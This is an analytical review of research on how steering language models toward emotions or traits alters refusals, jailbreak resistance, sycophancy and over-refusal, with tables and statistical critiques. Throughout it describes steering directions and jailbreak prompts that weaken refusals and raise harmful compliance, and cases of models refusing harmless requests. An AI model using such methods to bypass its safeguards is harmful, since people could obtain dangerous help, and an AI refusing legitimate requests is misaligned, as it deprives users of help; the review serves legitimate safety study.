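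These are relative changes. If the neutral model produced risky output for 30 of 100 requests, a 52.7% fall would leave about 14.

Moran Sun and colleagues conclude that some emotional states improve safety. They attribute the gains from low valence and low arousal to more analytical processing, and those from high dominance to more disciplined behaviour. But at high dominance, Qwen often gave a generic reply that it could not answer, and the share of valid answers fell sharply. Much of the 68.3% may therefore come from Qwen refusing more often. The safety experiment did not test this with harmless requests.

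Incomplete replies could explain some of the other gains, because a model that produces fewer usable replies will usually produce fewer harmful ones too. The researchers counted an answer as valid only if they could extract it from a reply of limited length. In the safety experiment, as in story writing, validity fell toward both ends of all three scales.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features linked to refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several ordinary benchmarks, even on safe inputs. Those features were not emotional, so E-STEER may not have the same effect, but a test that used only harmful requests would not detect it.

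E-STEER's controls do not cover safety either. When Moran Sun and colleagues replaced the valence features with random ones, the range of scores on a logic test shrank from 34.1% of the average to 3.4%. This is good evidence that the chosen features mattered for logic. Random features might also have made replies to harmful requests less usable, but Sun and colleagues did not run that comparison.

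### Effects that rise and then fall

With E-STEER, the model generally did best on logic, programming and mathematics at moderate settings and worse toward either extreme, which the researchers compare with the finding that people perform poorly when they are too agitated. Safety also improved most at moderate settings, but for arousal and valence, the safest settings differed from those that gave the best task results. An arousal of −3 gave the lowest risk, while an arousal of +3 gave the best task results, 4.7% above neutral. Low valence was also safer, while positive valence improved task scores by 3.4% on average.

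A reversal at high steering strengths may have more to do with the steering method than with emotion. Incoherent text scores badly on almost every test, so a curve that rises and then falls could combine a steady effect of emotion with growing damage to the text. HarmBench refusals showed a similar pattern when Sun and colleagues steered Llama toward unpleasantness, rising and then collapsing. Separating the two effects would require scoring only the coherent replies at each strength.

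In both studies, moderately low valence and low arousal made models more cautious with HarmBench requests, but the results differ on which matters more. On Llama, arousal had the steadier and often larger effect, whereas on Qwen3-8B, low valence reduced risk more than twice as much as low arousal. The difference could come from the models, since the arousal axis also had a weaker effect on Qwen3-8B than on Llama. It could also come from the measurements, since one study measured refusals and the other risky content, or from the steering, which covered every layer in one study and a single layer in the other.

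Dominance had the largest reported effect in E-STEER, but the evidence for it is inconsistent. Moran Sun and colleagues found that highly excited or confident states could still bypass the safeguards of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Confidence is a high-dominance state, yet high dominance appeared to make Qwen safest. If dominance does make models refuse more, an anger vector should raise refusals more than a fear vector, because the two emotions have nearly the same valence and arousal but anger usually involves a greater sense of control.

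## What steering toward anger, fear and other single emotions does to refusals

In addition to their work on the two axes, Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1-8B with six emotion vectors, one at a time and at every layer. All six raised the HarmBench refusal rate above the unsteered 86.5%. Anger raised it more than fear did, as the dominance result would suggest. The increase from joy is the opposite of the 2023 happiness result.

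### Refusal rates for six emotions

The table gives the refusal rate at three steering strengths, next to the valence and arousal that Llama assigned to each emotion word.

| Vector | Valence | Arousal | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
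| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

Even the weakest steering added 4 to 7 percentage points. Broken text probably didn't cause the increase at the two lower strengths, because Llama rarely produced it there. Sun and colleagues don't report how often Llama produced broken text with the emotion vectors at a strength of 0.30, where the rates for fear and excitement had stopped rising.

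They also report these vectors' effects only on harmful requests. Steering toward low arousal raised refusals of harmless questions far more than refusals of harmful ones, and the emotion vectors may do the same. A joy vector that made Llama refuse 95.5% of harmful requests would be much less impressive if it also made it refuse half of the harmless ones.

### Whether the emotions differ from one another

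Sun and colleagues do not state how many HarmBench requests they used. Nearly all their rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200. The 93.8% for excitement is an exception, perhaps because that count left out a few replies. If the number is 200, the unsteered model failed to refuse 27 requests. Steering at 0.30 cut this to 15 with fear, 9 with joy, 5 with anger and 3 with sadness.

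For two refusal rates p₁ and p₂, each from n requests, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. Anger's rise of 11 points over the baseline has a margin of 5.2 points either way, and joy's rise of 9 points has a margin of 5.5, so both are well outside sampling error. Fear's rise of 6 points has a margin of 6.0, which makes it borderline.

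The differences between emotions are less certain. Anger and joy differ by 2 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. Anger and fear differ by 5, with a margin of 4.2, and sadness and fear by 6, with a margin of 4.0. Each of the last two differences would be statistically significant if tested alone, but six emotions make 15 pairs, and with more comparisons, large differences are more likely to appear by chance. After a standard correction for the number of comparisons, even the difference between sadness and fear falls just short of significance.

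This formula treats the two sets of replies as independent, although they answer the same requests. Comparing the vectors request by request would be more sensitive and might confirm that fear raises refusals less than sadness or anger. It could not distinguish anger from joy, which differ by a net four requests. Even if all the disagreements were in the same direction, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

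The gaps may also come from differences in vector length. The arousal axis has a length of 1, but Sun and colleagues' formula for an emotion vector includes no rescaling. If they did not rescale the emotion vectors, a strength of 0.30 gives a bigger push with a longer vector, and fear might have a smaller effect than anger only because its vector is shorter.

Dominance does not explain the order either, because sadness, which people usually associate with a lack of control, produced the highest refusal rate.

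### Why these results are a problem for the arousal account

Llama's arousal ratings for five of the six emotions, all except sadness, were between 0.73 and 0.93. The results of steering along the arousal axis suggest that those five vectors should lower refusals and that only sadness should raise them. In Moran Sun and colleagues' Qwen3-8B results, sadness did raise refusals, but so did the other five emotions.

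Steering toward anger and steering toward joy had similar effects. The two emotions differ in valence but not in arousal, so valence cannot be the main influence. Arousal cannot be either, because both vectors had the opposite effect to the arousal axis. Something else that the two vectors share must have a stronger effect than either dimension. One candidate is general emotionality, which remains in each vector when a neutral baseline is used but which mean-centring removes from the axes.

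Sun and colleagues note the reversal and describe the results as expected. They say each emotion vector combines a valence part with an arousal part, and that emotions such as anger and disgust carry extra valence that adds to the total disturbance. This could explain why emotion vectors affect refusals as strongly as the arousal axis does, but it doesn't explain the direction of the effect. For anger, the two parts could have opposite effects, with unpleasantness raising refusals more than arousal lowers them. But joy and excitement are both pleasant and high in arousal, and steering toward pleasantness had lowered refusals of XSTest's harmless questions, so if anything both parts should have made the model refuse less.

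Their sycophancy tests show a similar mismatch. On the political questions, steering toward low arousal cut Llama's agreement with the user to 60.6%. Subtracting the sadness vector should raise arousal and therefore agreement, but agreement fell to 61.4%. Sun and colleagues argue that the two axes control sycophancy better than single emotions do. They name disgust as the strongest emotion, with an 11-point reduction, but sadness and fear have larger reductions in their own figures.

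A weaker version of the arousal account may still hold, in which all the emotion vectors share a push toward refusal and arousal slightly reduces it. That would explain why sadness had the highest refusal rate and excitement one of the lowest. It would not explain fear, which has a lower arousal rating than excitement but also a lower refusal rate. With only six emotions and such small gaps, the ranking could easily be a coincidence.

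### Joy and anger on a broader set of safety tests

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering toward joy lowered refusals on the same model, the opposite of the joy vector's effect on HarmBench requests. They studied emotion steering on four models (Llama 3.1-8B, a larger Llama, Google's Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3-4B) but ran the safety tests only on Llama 3.1-8B. They plot most of the results without printing the values, so the table gives the direction of each effect relative to the unsteered model.

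| Test | Joy | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | Much worse | Worse |
| Avoiding toxic language | Better | Worse |
| Protecting private information | Worse | Modestly better |
| Correcting false claims in a question | Worse | Worse |
| Avoiding stereotypes and bias | Worse | Little change |
| Judging moral dilemmas | Worse | Worse |

They also plot results for fear but do not discuss them, so this study adds little on whether fear and anger differ.

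A model scores better on several of these tests if it declines. One privacy measure is the share of requests the model refuses. In the test of preference bias, the model chooses between two options, such as video games and board games, and earns credit for staying neutral or refusing to choose. A joyful model that seldom declines would therefore do badly on jailbreaks, privacy and bias for the same reason. Banayeeanzade and colleagues similarly attribute anger's gain on privacy to terser replies that are more inclined toward refusal.

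That explanation fits the higher refusal rate under the anger vector but not the jailbreak result. The anger-steered model resisted jailbreaks less well than the unsteered one, though much better than the joy-steered one. Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request or surround it with other text, while HarmBench requests are usually blunt. Anger steering might make Llama more likely to refuse obviously harmful requests but also more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The two studies also built and applied their vectors differently, which may explain the disagreement instead.

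Steering toward anger or joy made the model less reliable when a question contained a false claim. When steered toward anger, the model corrected the claim that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak had developed Google, but then invented a founder called Larry Mullen and called the other founder an idiot. When steered toward joy, it rejected the claim that Apple made the first smartphone, but credited a Motorola phone that never existed. In these examples, the model made its errors after rejecting the false claim, which points to damaged recall more than to a tendency to please the user.

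The model's results again differed from findings in human psychology. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite DeSteno and colleagues (2004), who found that anger increased people's automatic prejudice against outsiders. Steering the model toward anger barely changed its bias scores, and steering it toward joy made them worse.

### Angry language and harmful help

The toxicity test measures rude, disrespectful and abusive language, which can appear in a refusal, so anger's effect on toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that it makes a model more dangerous. When asked for help with a counterfeit identity, the angry model gave none. It wrote that it couldn't help, then swore at the user. That reply had a toxicity score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the unsteered model's reply and 0.39 for the joyful model's.

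In another example, a jailbreak prompt asked for a hurtful opinion from someone happy that their teacher was in hospital. All three versions of the model complied by writing a story. In the angry version's story, a character raged at the teacher, and in the joyful version's, a character danced around the living room with friends at the news. Anger changed the tone of the reply here but not whether the model complied.

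The joyful model used less toxic language but complied with more jailbreaks, so a filter that looked only for abusive wording would rate it as safer. To measure harmful compliance, a judge has to ignore tone and check whether the reply contains something the user could act on. The refusal rates from Sun and colleagues don't settle how anger affects harmful compliance, because they don't show how useful the few replies that weren't refusals were.

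Steering toward anger may also make a model condemn more. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that anger-steered models often misjudge ordinary behaviour. When asked about a roommate who opened a juice box while the narrator slept, the anger-steered model called the action wrong and infuriating, while the unsteered and joy-steered models found nothing wrong with it. If this extends to requests, an anger-steered model would refuse more harmful ones because it objects to more things in general, so it should refuse more harmless ones too. Nobody has reported testing this prediction for the anger vector.

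### When the user's words carry the emotion

*EmoRSS* tested distressed wording in the requests themselves, without adding an emotion vector to the model. The tests drew on 512 requests from four collections. As with the anger and fear vectors, an unpleasant, high-arousal emotion was followed by more refusals, though here the refusals were of harmless requests.

One request asked for help with a fictional story that resembles a deception. Llama gave step-by-step advice when the user claimed to feel calm and balanced, but refused and suggested a mental health professional when the user reported racing thoughts and deep distress. Refusing makes sense when a user might be at risk, but an emotion vector does not give the model that reason to refuse. The calm request, used as the comparison, also expressed an emotion. If the other comparison requests also opened with a claim of calm, the study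 measured the difference between distress and calm, and some of the gap could come from calm users receiving more help than usual.

To test the cause, the researchers examined how distress changes the model's activations. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict from the activations whether the model would refuse, and used the best one to define a refusal direction. They chose the 32 sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with that direction and measured how much distress changed them on average. Distress moved activations toward refusal on harmless requests, by 0.16 standard deviations on Llama 3.1-8B and 0.21 on Qwen3-8B, but hardly moved them on harmful requests.

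If this shift causes the extra refusals, subtracting it should remove them. The table shows the share of harmless requests that received no useful answer.

| Condition | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No distress | 18.23% | 5.73% |
| Distress | 21.35% | 22.92% |
| Distress, with the shift subtracted | 20.83% | 18.75% |
| Distress, with a shift in random features subtracted | 21.35% | 21.35% |

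On Llama, refusals fall by one request out of 128, which is not evidence either way. On Qwen, they fall by four to eight requests, depending on which collections the requests came from, because the researchers averaged across three collections of different sizes. This reverses about a quarter of the increase that distress caused, while subtracting a shift in random features reversed about a tenth. The shift being tested probably contributes to the extra refusals on Qwen, but most of the increase must have another source.

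This effect is smaller than the uncertainty about what counts as an answer. The percentages imply that Llama left 25 distressed requests unanswered and Qwen left 27. When the researchers sorted the same replies into finer categories, which separated comforting remarks from explicit refusals, they counted 30 for Llama and 18 for Qwen.

They also tried subtracting a much larger multiple of the shift, 20 times its measured size on Llama and 10 times on Qwen. The share of harmless requests left unanswered fell to 7.29% on both models. This remedies over-refusal, although harmful compliance on Qwen rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because Llama left 18.23% of harmless requests unanswered even without distress. To get as low as 7.29%, the larger subtraction must also have removed refusals that distress had not produced.

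### Fear and harmful choices

Fear might make a model more willing to cause harm in ways that a refusal test would miss. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) mainly studied a vector for pain, but it also tested a fear vector for comparison. The tests used Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, fine-tuned to stop denying that it has feelings when asked about its own state. The model had to choose between two labelled buttons. In one choice, the first button permanently deleted the user's poems and the photos of their children, and the second did nothing.

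Across four choices of this kind, the model picked the harmful button in 0% to 1.5% of trials without steering, 3% to 16% with the fear vector, and 8% to 19% with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors had at least as much effect as the fear vector, so these results give no evidence that the fear vector's effect came from fear itself.

A larger version of the model gave a different result on one photo-deletion choice, with 22% for fear and 11% for random vectors. The fear figure depended on which button came first, and Tagliabue and colleagues excluded 58 malformed answers, so the difference is not strong evidence that fear has a special effect.

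Another of their tests comes closer to measuring refusal, because the model chose between a button that carried out a harmful request and one that declined it. The 32B model chose to carry out the request in 9% of trials without steering, 34% with the fear vector and 41% with random vectors, so the increase under fear steering is not strong evidence that fear itself makes a model compliant.

Pressing a button is also much easier than writing a harmful reply. The model only had to name one of two buttons, so the 34% cannot be compared with the 92.5% refusal rate that Llama showed under its own fear vector. Random vectors hardly changed Llama's refusal rate, but they shifted the button choice by 32 points. The effect of a random vector evidently depends on the model, the steering strength and the task, so the random controls from one experiment cannot stand in for missing ones in another.

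## The view that steering works through the opening words of a reply

A language model's next token depends on the words it has already written, so a reply that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, and one that starts with "Here" usually continues as an answer. Sun and colleagues use this to explain why steering along the valence and arousal axes changes refusals, an explanation they call lexical mediation. They propose that words typical of refusals and words typical of compliant replies lie in different parts of the valence-arousal plane, so steering makes one group more likely and the other less likely, which affects how the reply starts and therefore how it continues.

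If this view is right, steering could make a model answer a harmful request just by changing the odds of its first word. The model would not have to be in anything like a good mood or misjudge the request.

### Signature tokens and the odds of a refusal

Llama 3.1-8B opened 83.4% of its refusals with "I", but only 4.6% of its compliant replies. "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in no compliant replies. Compliant replies varied more. "Here" appeared in 19.1% of them and "Yes" in 8.2%. The researchers used counts like these to choose 21 signature tokens, each common in one kind of reply and rare or absent in the other.

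They then measured how arousal steering changed the log-odds of a refusal opening on HarmBench. To get the log-odds, they divided the total probability of the refusal tokens by the total probability of the compliance tokens and took the logarithm.

| Arousal strength | Average change in log-odds | Requests where a refusal token was the likeliest opening | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | +5.20 | 97% | 93.5% |
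| −0.10 | +1.89 | 94% | 90.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 91% | 86.5% |
| 0.10 | −2.18 | 88% | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | −5.63 | 68% | 59.5% |

A change of −5.63 divides the odds of a refusal opening by about 279, yet it changed the most likely opening for only 23% of requests. An invented example shows how this can happen. It has two requests, and every reply opens with either a refusal token or a compliance token.

- The first request has a 95% chance of a refusal opening, or odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by 279 leaves odds of 0.07 to 1, a chance of about 6%.
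- The second has a 99.99% chance, or odds of 9,999 to 1. Dividing by 279 leaves odds of 36 to 1, a chance of about 97%.

If steering shifted the log-odds by the same amount for every request, the most likely opening would change only for requests where the probability of a refusal opening started below about 99.6%. That probability must therefore have started higher for about two-thirds of the HarmBench requests to Llama. This fits with refusals falling slowly at first, since each 0.10 of steering strength changes the log-odds by only about 2.

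The refusal rate clearly changes with the opening word, but that doesn't show that the opening word causes the refusal. Llama usually begins a refusal with "I", so if steering changed an earlier decision about whether to refuse, the first word would change just as much.

### Freezing the signature tokens

Sun and colleagues tested whether the 21 signature tokens play a causal role in refusal. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The researchers recorded the 21 tokens' logits at the first position of the reply and held them at those values at every later position. The refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing the logits of 21 random tokens instead left it at 86.5%.

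The freeze affects only what comes after the first word. Normally, "can't" gets a high score once the model has written "I". The freeze holds that score at its first-position value, so the model is less likely to complete "I can't". This shows that Llama needs these tokens to write its usual refusals. But the freeze removes most refusals even without steering, so the experiment doesn't show that emotion affects refusals only through these tokens.

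Sun and colleagues also don't report what the other replies contained. "I" keeps the high score it had at the start, which could make the model repeat the word, so some of the lost refusals may have become broken text. The control is also weak, because Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 21 chosen at random would seldom appear in any reply, so freezing them could hardly matter. Freezing 21 common words unrelated to refusal would have been a fairer comparison.

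They repeated the freeze while steering toward low arousal and concluded that the steering effect collapses. Their figures don't support this.

| Signature tokens | No steering | Arousal at −0.10 | Rise in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 86.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 points |
| Frozen | 26.0% | 44.0% | 18 points |

Steering raised refusals more with the tokens frozen than with them free. Part of the reason is that a refusal rate of 86.5% has little room to rise, but the effect is still more than twice as large in log-odds. This doesn't prove that steering bypasses the signature tokens, because steering can still change the first word. It may also have changed the frozen scores, if the researchers recorded them with steering on. A cleaner test would freeze the tokens at their unsteered scores, keep the unsteered first word, and steer only the rest of the reply. If refusals still rose, steering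 would have to be working through something else as well.

Sun and colleagues say steering may affect planning or attention in ways they did not measure, and they do not claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

### Output-layer geometry and neurons

The output layer stores one vector for each token. A token's score depends on how well its vector lines up with the model's final activation, so steering can raise a score directly by moving the activation toward that token's vector. The refusal tokens averaged −0.011 on the valence axis and −0.007 on the arousal axis, while the compliance tokens averaged 0.012 and about 0. Steering toward pleasantness or high arousal should therefore favour compliance.

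However, the gap between the groups is about three times as wide for valence (0.023) as for arousal (0.007). If this geometry controlled refusals, valence should have the stronger effect, but arousal affected refusals more steadily and lowered them further. The paper gives the direction from one group to the other as 256 degrees, which would be mostly arousal, but its reported averages imply about 197 degrees, which is mostly valence.

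The gap also looks too small to explain the measured change in log-odds. If all 32 layers pushed the activation by 0.30 in the same direction, and the pushes reached the output layer unchanged, they would shift the scores by only about 0.07 (32 × 0.30 × 0.007). The measured change was about 80 times larger. This comparison is rough because Llama rescales its activations before the output layer, but most of the change probably comes from how later layers respond to steering.

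Evidence from steering with refusal directions supports the same conclusion. *What Drives Representation Steering?* traced how such steering spreads through three small models from different families. About a tenth of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The most important connections led to the output layer, to the feed-forward blocks that process each token separately, and to the part of attention that carries content from one token to another. The output layer is therefore one of several routes through which steering acts, at least for refusal directions.

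Sun and colleagues also looked for neurons that promote the signature tokens. They ranked neurons in layers 16 to 31 by how strongly their outputs promoted refusal tokens. The top 50 tended to point away from high arousal, as lexical mediation predicts. Removing those 50 lowered Llama's refusals by about 2%, and removing the top 500 lowered them by about 5%, while removing random neurons changed them by at most 0.5%. The top-ranked neurons therefore contribute to refusals, but only slightly.

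When the researchers applied the output layer to activations from earlier layers, "cannot" and "unable" were already prominent at layer 18 after harmful requests, even though Llama rarely opens a reply with either word. The middle layers therefore seem to represent something closer to refusal in general than to the choice of "I" as the first word.

### Results that lexical mediation has trouble explaining

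The joy vector made Llama refuse more often, as did the other five emotion vectors, even though joy's position in the plane (pleasant and high in arousal) should favour compliance tokens. Sun and colleagues do not report first-token probabilities for these vectors. One untested possibility is that emotional Reddit comments are often in the first person, so vectors made from them raise the probability of "I". After a harmful request, a reply that begins with "I" would tend to continue as "I can't". If so, the joy vector should also make more replies to harmless requests begin with "I".

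Arousal steering also changed how often Llama agreed with users on multiple-choice political questions. Choosing between fixed options doesn't depend on whether a reply starts with "I" or "Here". If steering works through particular words in this case too, they must be different words, and the researchers do not identify them.

### How far refusals depend on the first few tokens

The idea that refusals depend heavily on their opening words is older than lexical mediation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma models before and after safety training and found that the training changed their predictions far more for the first few tokens of a reply than for later ones. Even a model without safety training usually continued safely if its reply began with a refusal phrase.

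Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that models which refuse nearly all harmful requests seldom stop once they have begun a harmful reply. But the models' activations still distinguish harmful text from harmless text. If emotion steering changes only the opening words, this internal signal of harm should stay strong under steering too.

Random sampling gives some idea of how much word choice alone affects refusals. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Raising it doesn't change the model's scores for the first token, so any effect on refusals comes through the words the model picks. At a temperature of 2, the log-odds halve. In the two-request example, the 95% chance of a refusal opening would fall to 81%, and the 99.99% chance to 99%. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including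 Llama 3.1-8B, at this temperature. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the requests they had refused when always picking the most likely token. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten attempts produced a coherent reply that was not a refusal. Different words can therefore turn a refusal into another kind of reply without emotional steering, though the models usually still refuse.

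Training may explain why the opening matters so much. Training a model to begin a refusal with "I" pushes its final activation toward the output vector for "I". If every example begins the same way, they all push in the same direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, measures the variety of openings as 1 divided by the share of the most common one. A set of refusals in which 83.4% began with "I" would score 1.2, while a set with 16 equally common openings would score 16.

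Labunets trained a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening words. Removing the model's refusal direction eliminated fewer refusals when the openings were more varied. In a model trained on uniform refusals, the tendency to refuse and the tendency to start with "I" may be partly the same thing, which would make it hard to tell which one steering changes. The experiment covered only one model and did not include emotion vectors.

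Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found a similar link in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They compared open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with multiple-choice versions that required a letter as the answer. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they usually refused in open form. At layer 11 in Llama, the activations for these usually refused questions had a similarity to the refusal direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in open form, but less than 0.04 in multiple-choice form.

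The required format thus weakened the refusal signal well before the model chose its first word. If the format had only blocked the word "I", the signal should have stayed strong. A letter is much less useful to someone seeking harmful help than a written explanation, so the very low refusal rate here overstates the danger.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the reply. A simple form of lexical mediation cannot work at the start of that reasoning, because the usual first words don't distinguish refusals from answers. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. Most of these models' outputs began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the models went on to refuse.

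The beginning can still affect whether the answer is harmful. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word, such as "Safety", cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in the version based on Llama and from 49.2% to 20.1% in one based on Qwen. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) likewise found that redirecting a few early reasoning steps usually kept the later ones safe.

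Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, selected requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on its reasoning. In the same Llama-based model, the first sentence often determined whether the model refused. Two first sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome became clear more gradually. Steering that changed only the first word would probably matter less there, because many later sentences could still change the outcome.

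The end of the reasoning may be a second weak point. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusals from a model's activations. In several models with poor safety records, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply just before the answer. Qwen3's reasoning models and Microsoft's Phi showed little or no drop. An emotion vector might therefore affect some models at the start of the answer, even if it hardly changed their reasoning.

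Refusals in these models also rely less on stock phrases. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) checked 50 replies from the Llama-based DeepSeek model by hand and found that a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" caught only 36% of its refusals. A list of 21 signature tokens drawn from ordinary Llama would probably miss many of these refusals too. Steering against refusal worked much better when the model could rewrite its reasoning than when the researchers kept the original reasoning in place, so the reasoning text helps sustain a refusal.

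The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse. Training on written reasons for each decision produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods, which were more similar to each other. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer it. The effect of safety training then extended across the whole assessment and peaked near the decision, rather than concentrating in the first few tokens.

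## The view that many kinds of steering weaken refusals, emotional or not

Joy vectors lowered Llama 3.1-8B's refusals in one study and raised them in another, which is hard to explain if joy has a consistent effect. A simpler explanation is that emotion is incidental, and a vector weakens refusals whenever it happens to push activations away from refusal. Two joy vectors made from different texts could then have opposite effects because one points slightly toward refusal and the other slightly away. This explanation also fits the finding that steering toward self-awareness, or toward answers in JSON (a data format that computer programs read), can make a model give more harmful help.

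### The refusal direction

To compute a refusal direction, researchers usually average a model's activations over harmful requests, average them again over harmless requests, and subtract:

r = μ − ν

where μ is the harmful average and ν the harmless one. If μ is (2, 3) and ν is (2, 1), then r is (0, 2), so only the second number separates the two kinds of request. Adding r moves an activation toward the harmful average and makes a refusal more likely, while subtracting it makes one less likely. Yang and colleagues used the same calculation for a reasoning model. On Llama 3.1-8B, Sun and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction at a strength of 0.45 raised refusals of harmless questions from 19.7% to 93.3% on OKTest and from 8.4% to 94.4% on XSTest.

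The cosine similarity between another vector and this direction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the vector (0.6, −0.8) has a cosine similarity of −0.8 to r. Steering with it at a strength of 2 moves the activation 1.6 units away from refusal, even if the researcher built the vector to change something else.

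### An audit of nine vectors

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether this kind of overlap predicts damage to safety. For each of six open-weight models (Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5), they made nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and self-awareness. They computed each vector from multiple-choice questions by subtracting the activations for an answer without the trait from those for an answer with it.

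They then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with each of two simple jailbreak prompts. Their judge checked the whole reply for harmful content, so an agreeable opening alone did not count as compliance. They excluded incoherent replies, which almost always made up less than 5% of the total. Their results therefore measure harmful compliance more closely than refusal rates do.

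Without steering, Qwen 14B gave harmful help on 4% of requests. Steering toward self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak prompt raised it to 80%. The rise to 42% was unusually large. On plain requests, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points, and the average changes were much smaller.

| Model | Average change, plain requests | Average change, jailbreak prompts | Correlation with refusal overlap, plain requests |
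|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 points | 2.4 points | −0.82 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 points | 3.9 points | −0.95 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 points | 5.0 points | −0.92 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 points | 10.8 points | −0.96 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 points | 18.1 points | −0.78 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 points | 15.3 points | −0.92 |

These averages don't distinguish increases in harmful compliance from decreases. Some vectors made the models safer, and reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. The audit therefore shows that steering often changes refusals, but not that it generally weakens them. The averages for plain requests are also about as large as the 2 to 3 points by which random directions changed Llama 3.1-8B's refusal rate. Li and colleagues report no random-direction control, so the averages alone can't show that the content of the vectors mattered.

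The last column of the table is better evidence. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how quickly harmful compliance rose with steering strength and compared this with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The correlations are strongly negative, so vectors pointing away from refusal tended to increase harmful compliance and those pointing toward it tended to reduce it. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, so a correlation of −0.78 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to −0.95. But all six models showed the same pattern on plain requests, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Under one of the jailbreak prompts, the relationship disappeared in the smallest model, Qwen 3B, but held in the other five.

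General damage to the models probably doesn't explain the results. Scores on two knowledge tests usually changed by less than 5 points, although one of Qwen 7B's scores changed by as much as 12. Gemma's scores on one of the tests are uninformative, because even before steering it got only 22% of the four-option questions right, and guessing would get about 25%.

### Whether overlap causes the damage

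To test whether the overlap causes the change in harmful compliance, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector:

v′ = v − (v · r̂)r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, and v · r̂ is how far v extends along it. If v = (0.6, −0.8) and r̂ = (0, 1), then v · r̂ is −0.8 and the corrected vector is (0.6, 0). The corrected vector still changes the first number but no longer pushes directly toward or away from refusal.

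Correcting the vectors shrank the average change in harmful compliance on plain requests by only 6% to 25%, depending on the model. If overlap were the whole cause, the change should have disappeared. Direct overlap therefore seems to cause part of the effect, but most of it has another source.

This is compatible with the strong correlations. Suppose vectors that overlap with the refusal direction also contain other components that affect refusal, so that each vector's effect on harmful compliance is five times what its overlap alone would produce. Overlap would then predict the effects perfectly, but removing it would reduce each effect by only a fifth. To explain the remaining effect, Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed only one, and that later layers may convert a push at right angles to the refusal direction into movement along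 it.

They also conclude that a vector's effect on safety depends on its geometry, not its meaning. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally increased harmful compliance, as their names would suggest. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems reduced it. So did a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

A vector's geometry is harder to separate from its meaning than this conclusion implies. Since this refusal direction partly represents harmful subject matter, a vector for a hostile opinion may align with it because the vector makes any request seem more hostile. The same could be true of the anger and disgust vectors that raised refusals on Llama 3.1-8B. If so, their emotional content would be the reason they overlap with the refusal direction. A first test would be to measure each emotion vector's cosine similarity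 to that direction, but Sun and colleagues don't report these figures for individual emotions.

### Steering for useful purposes

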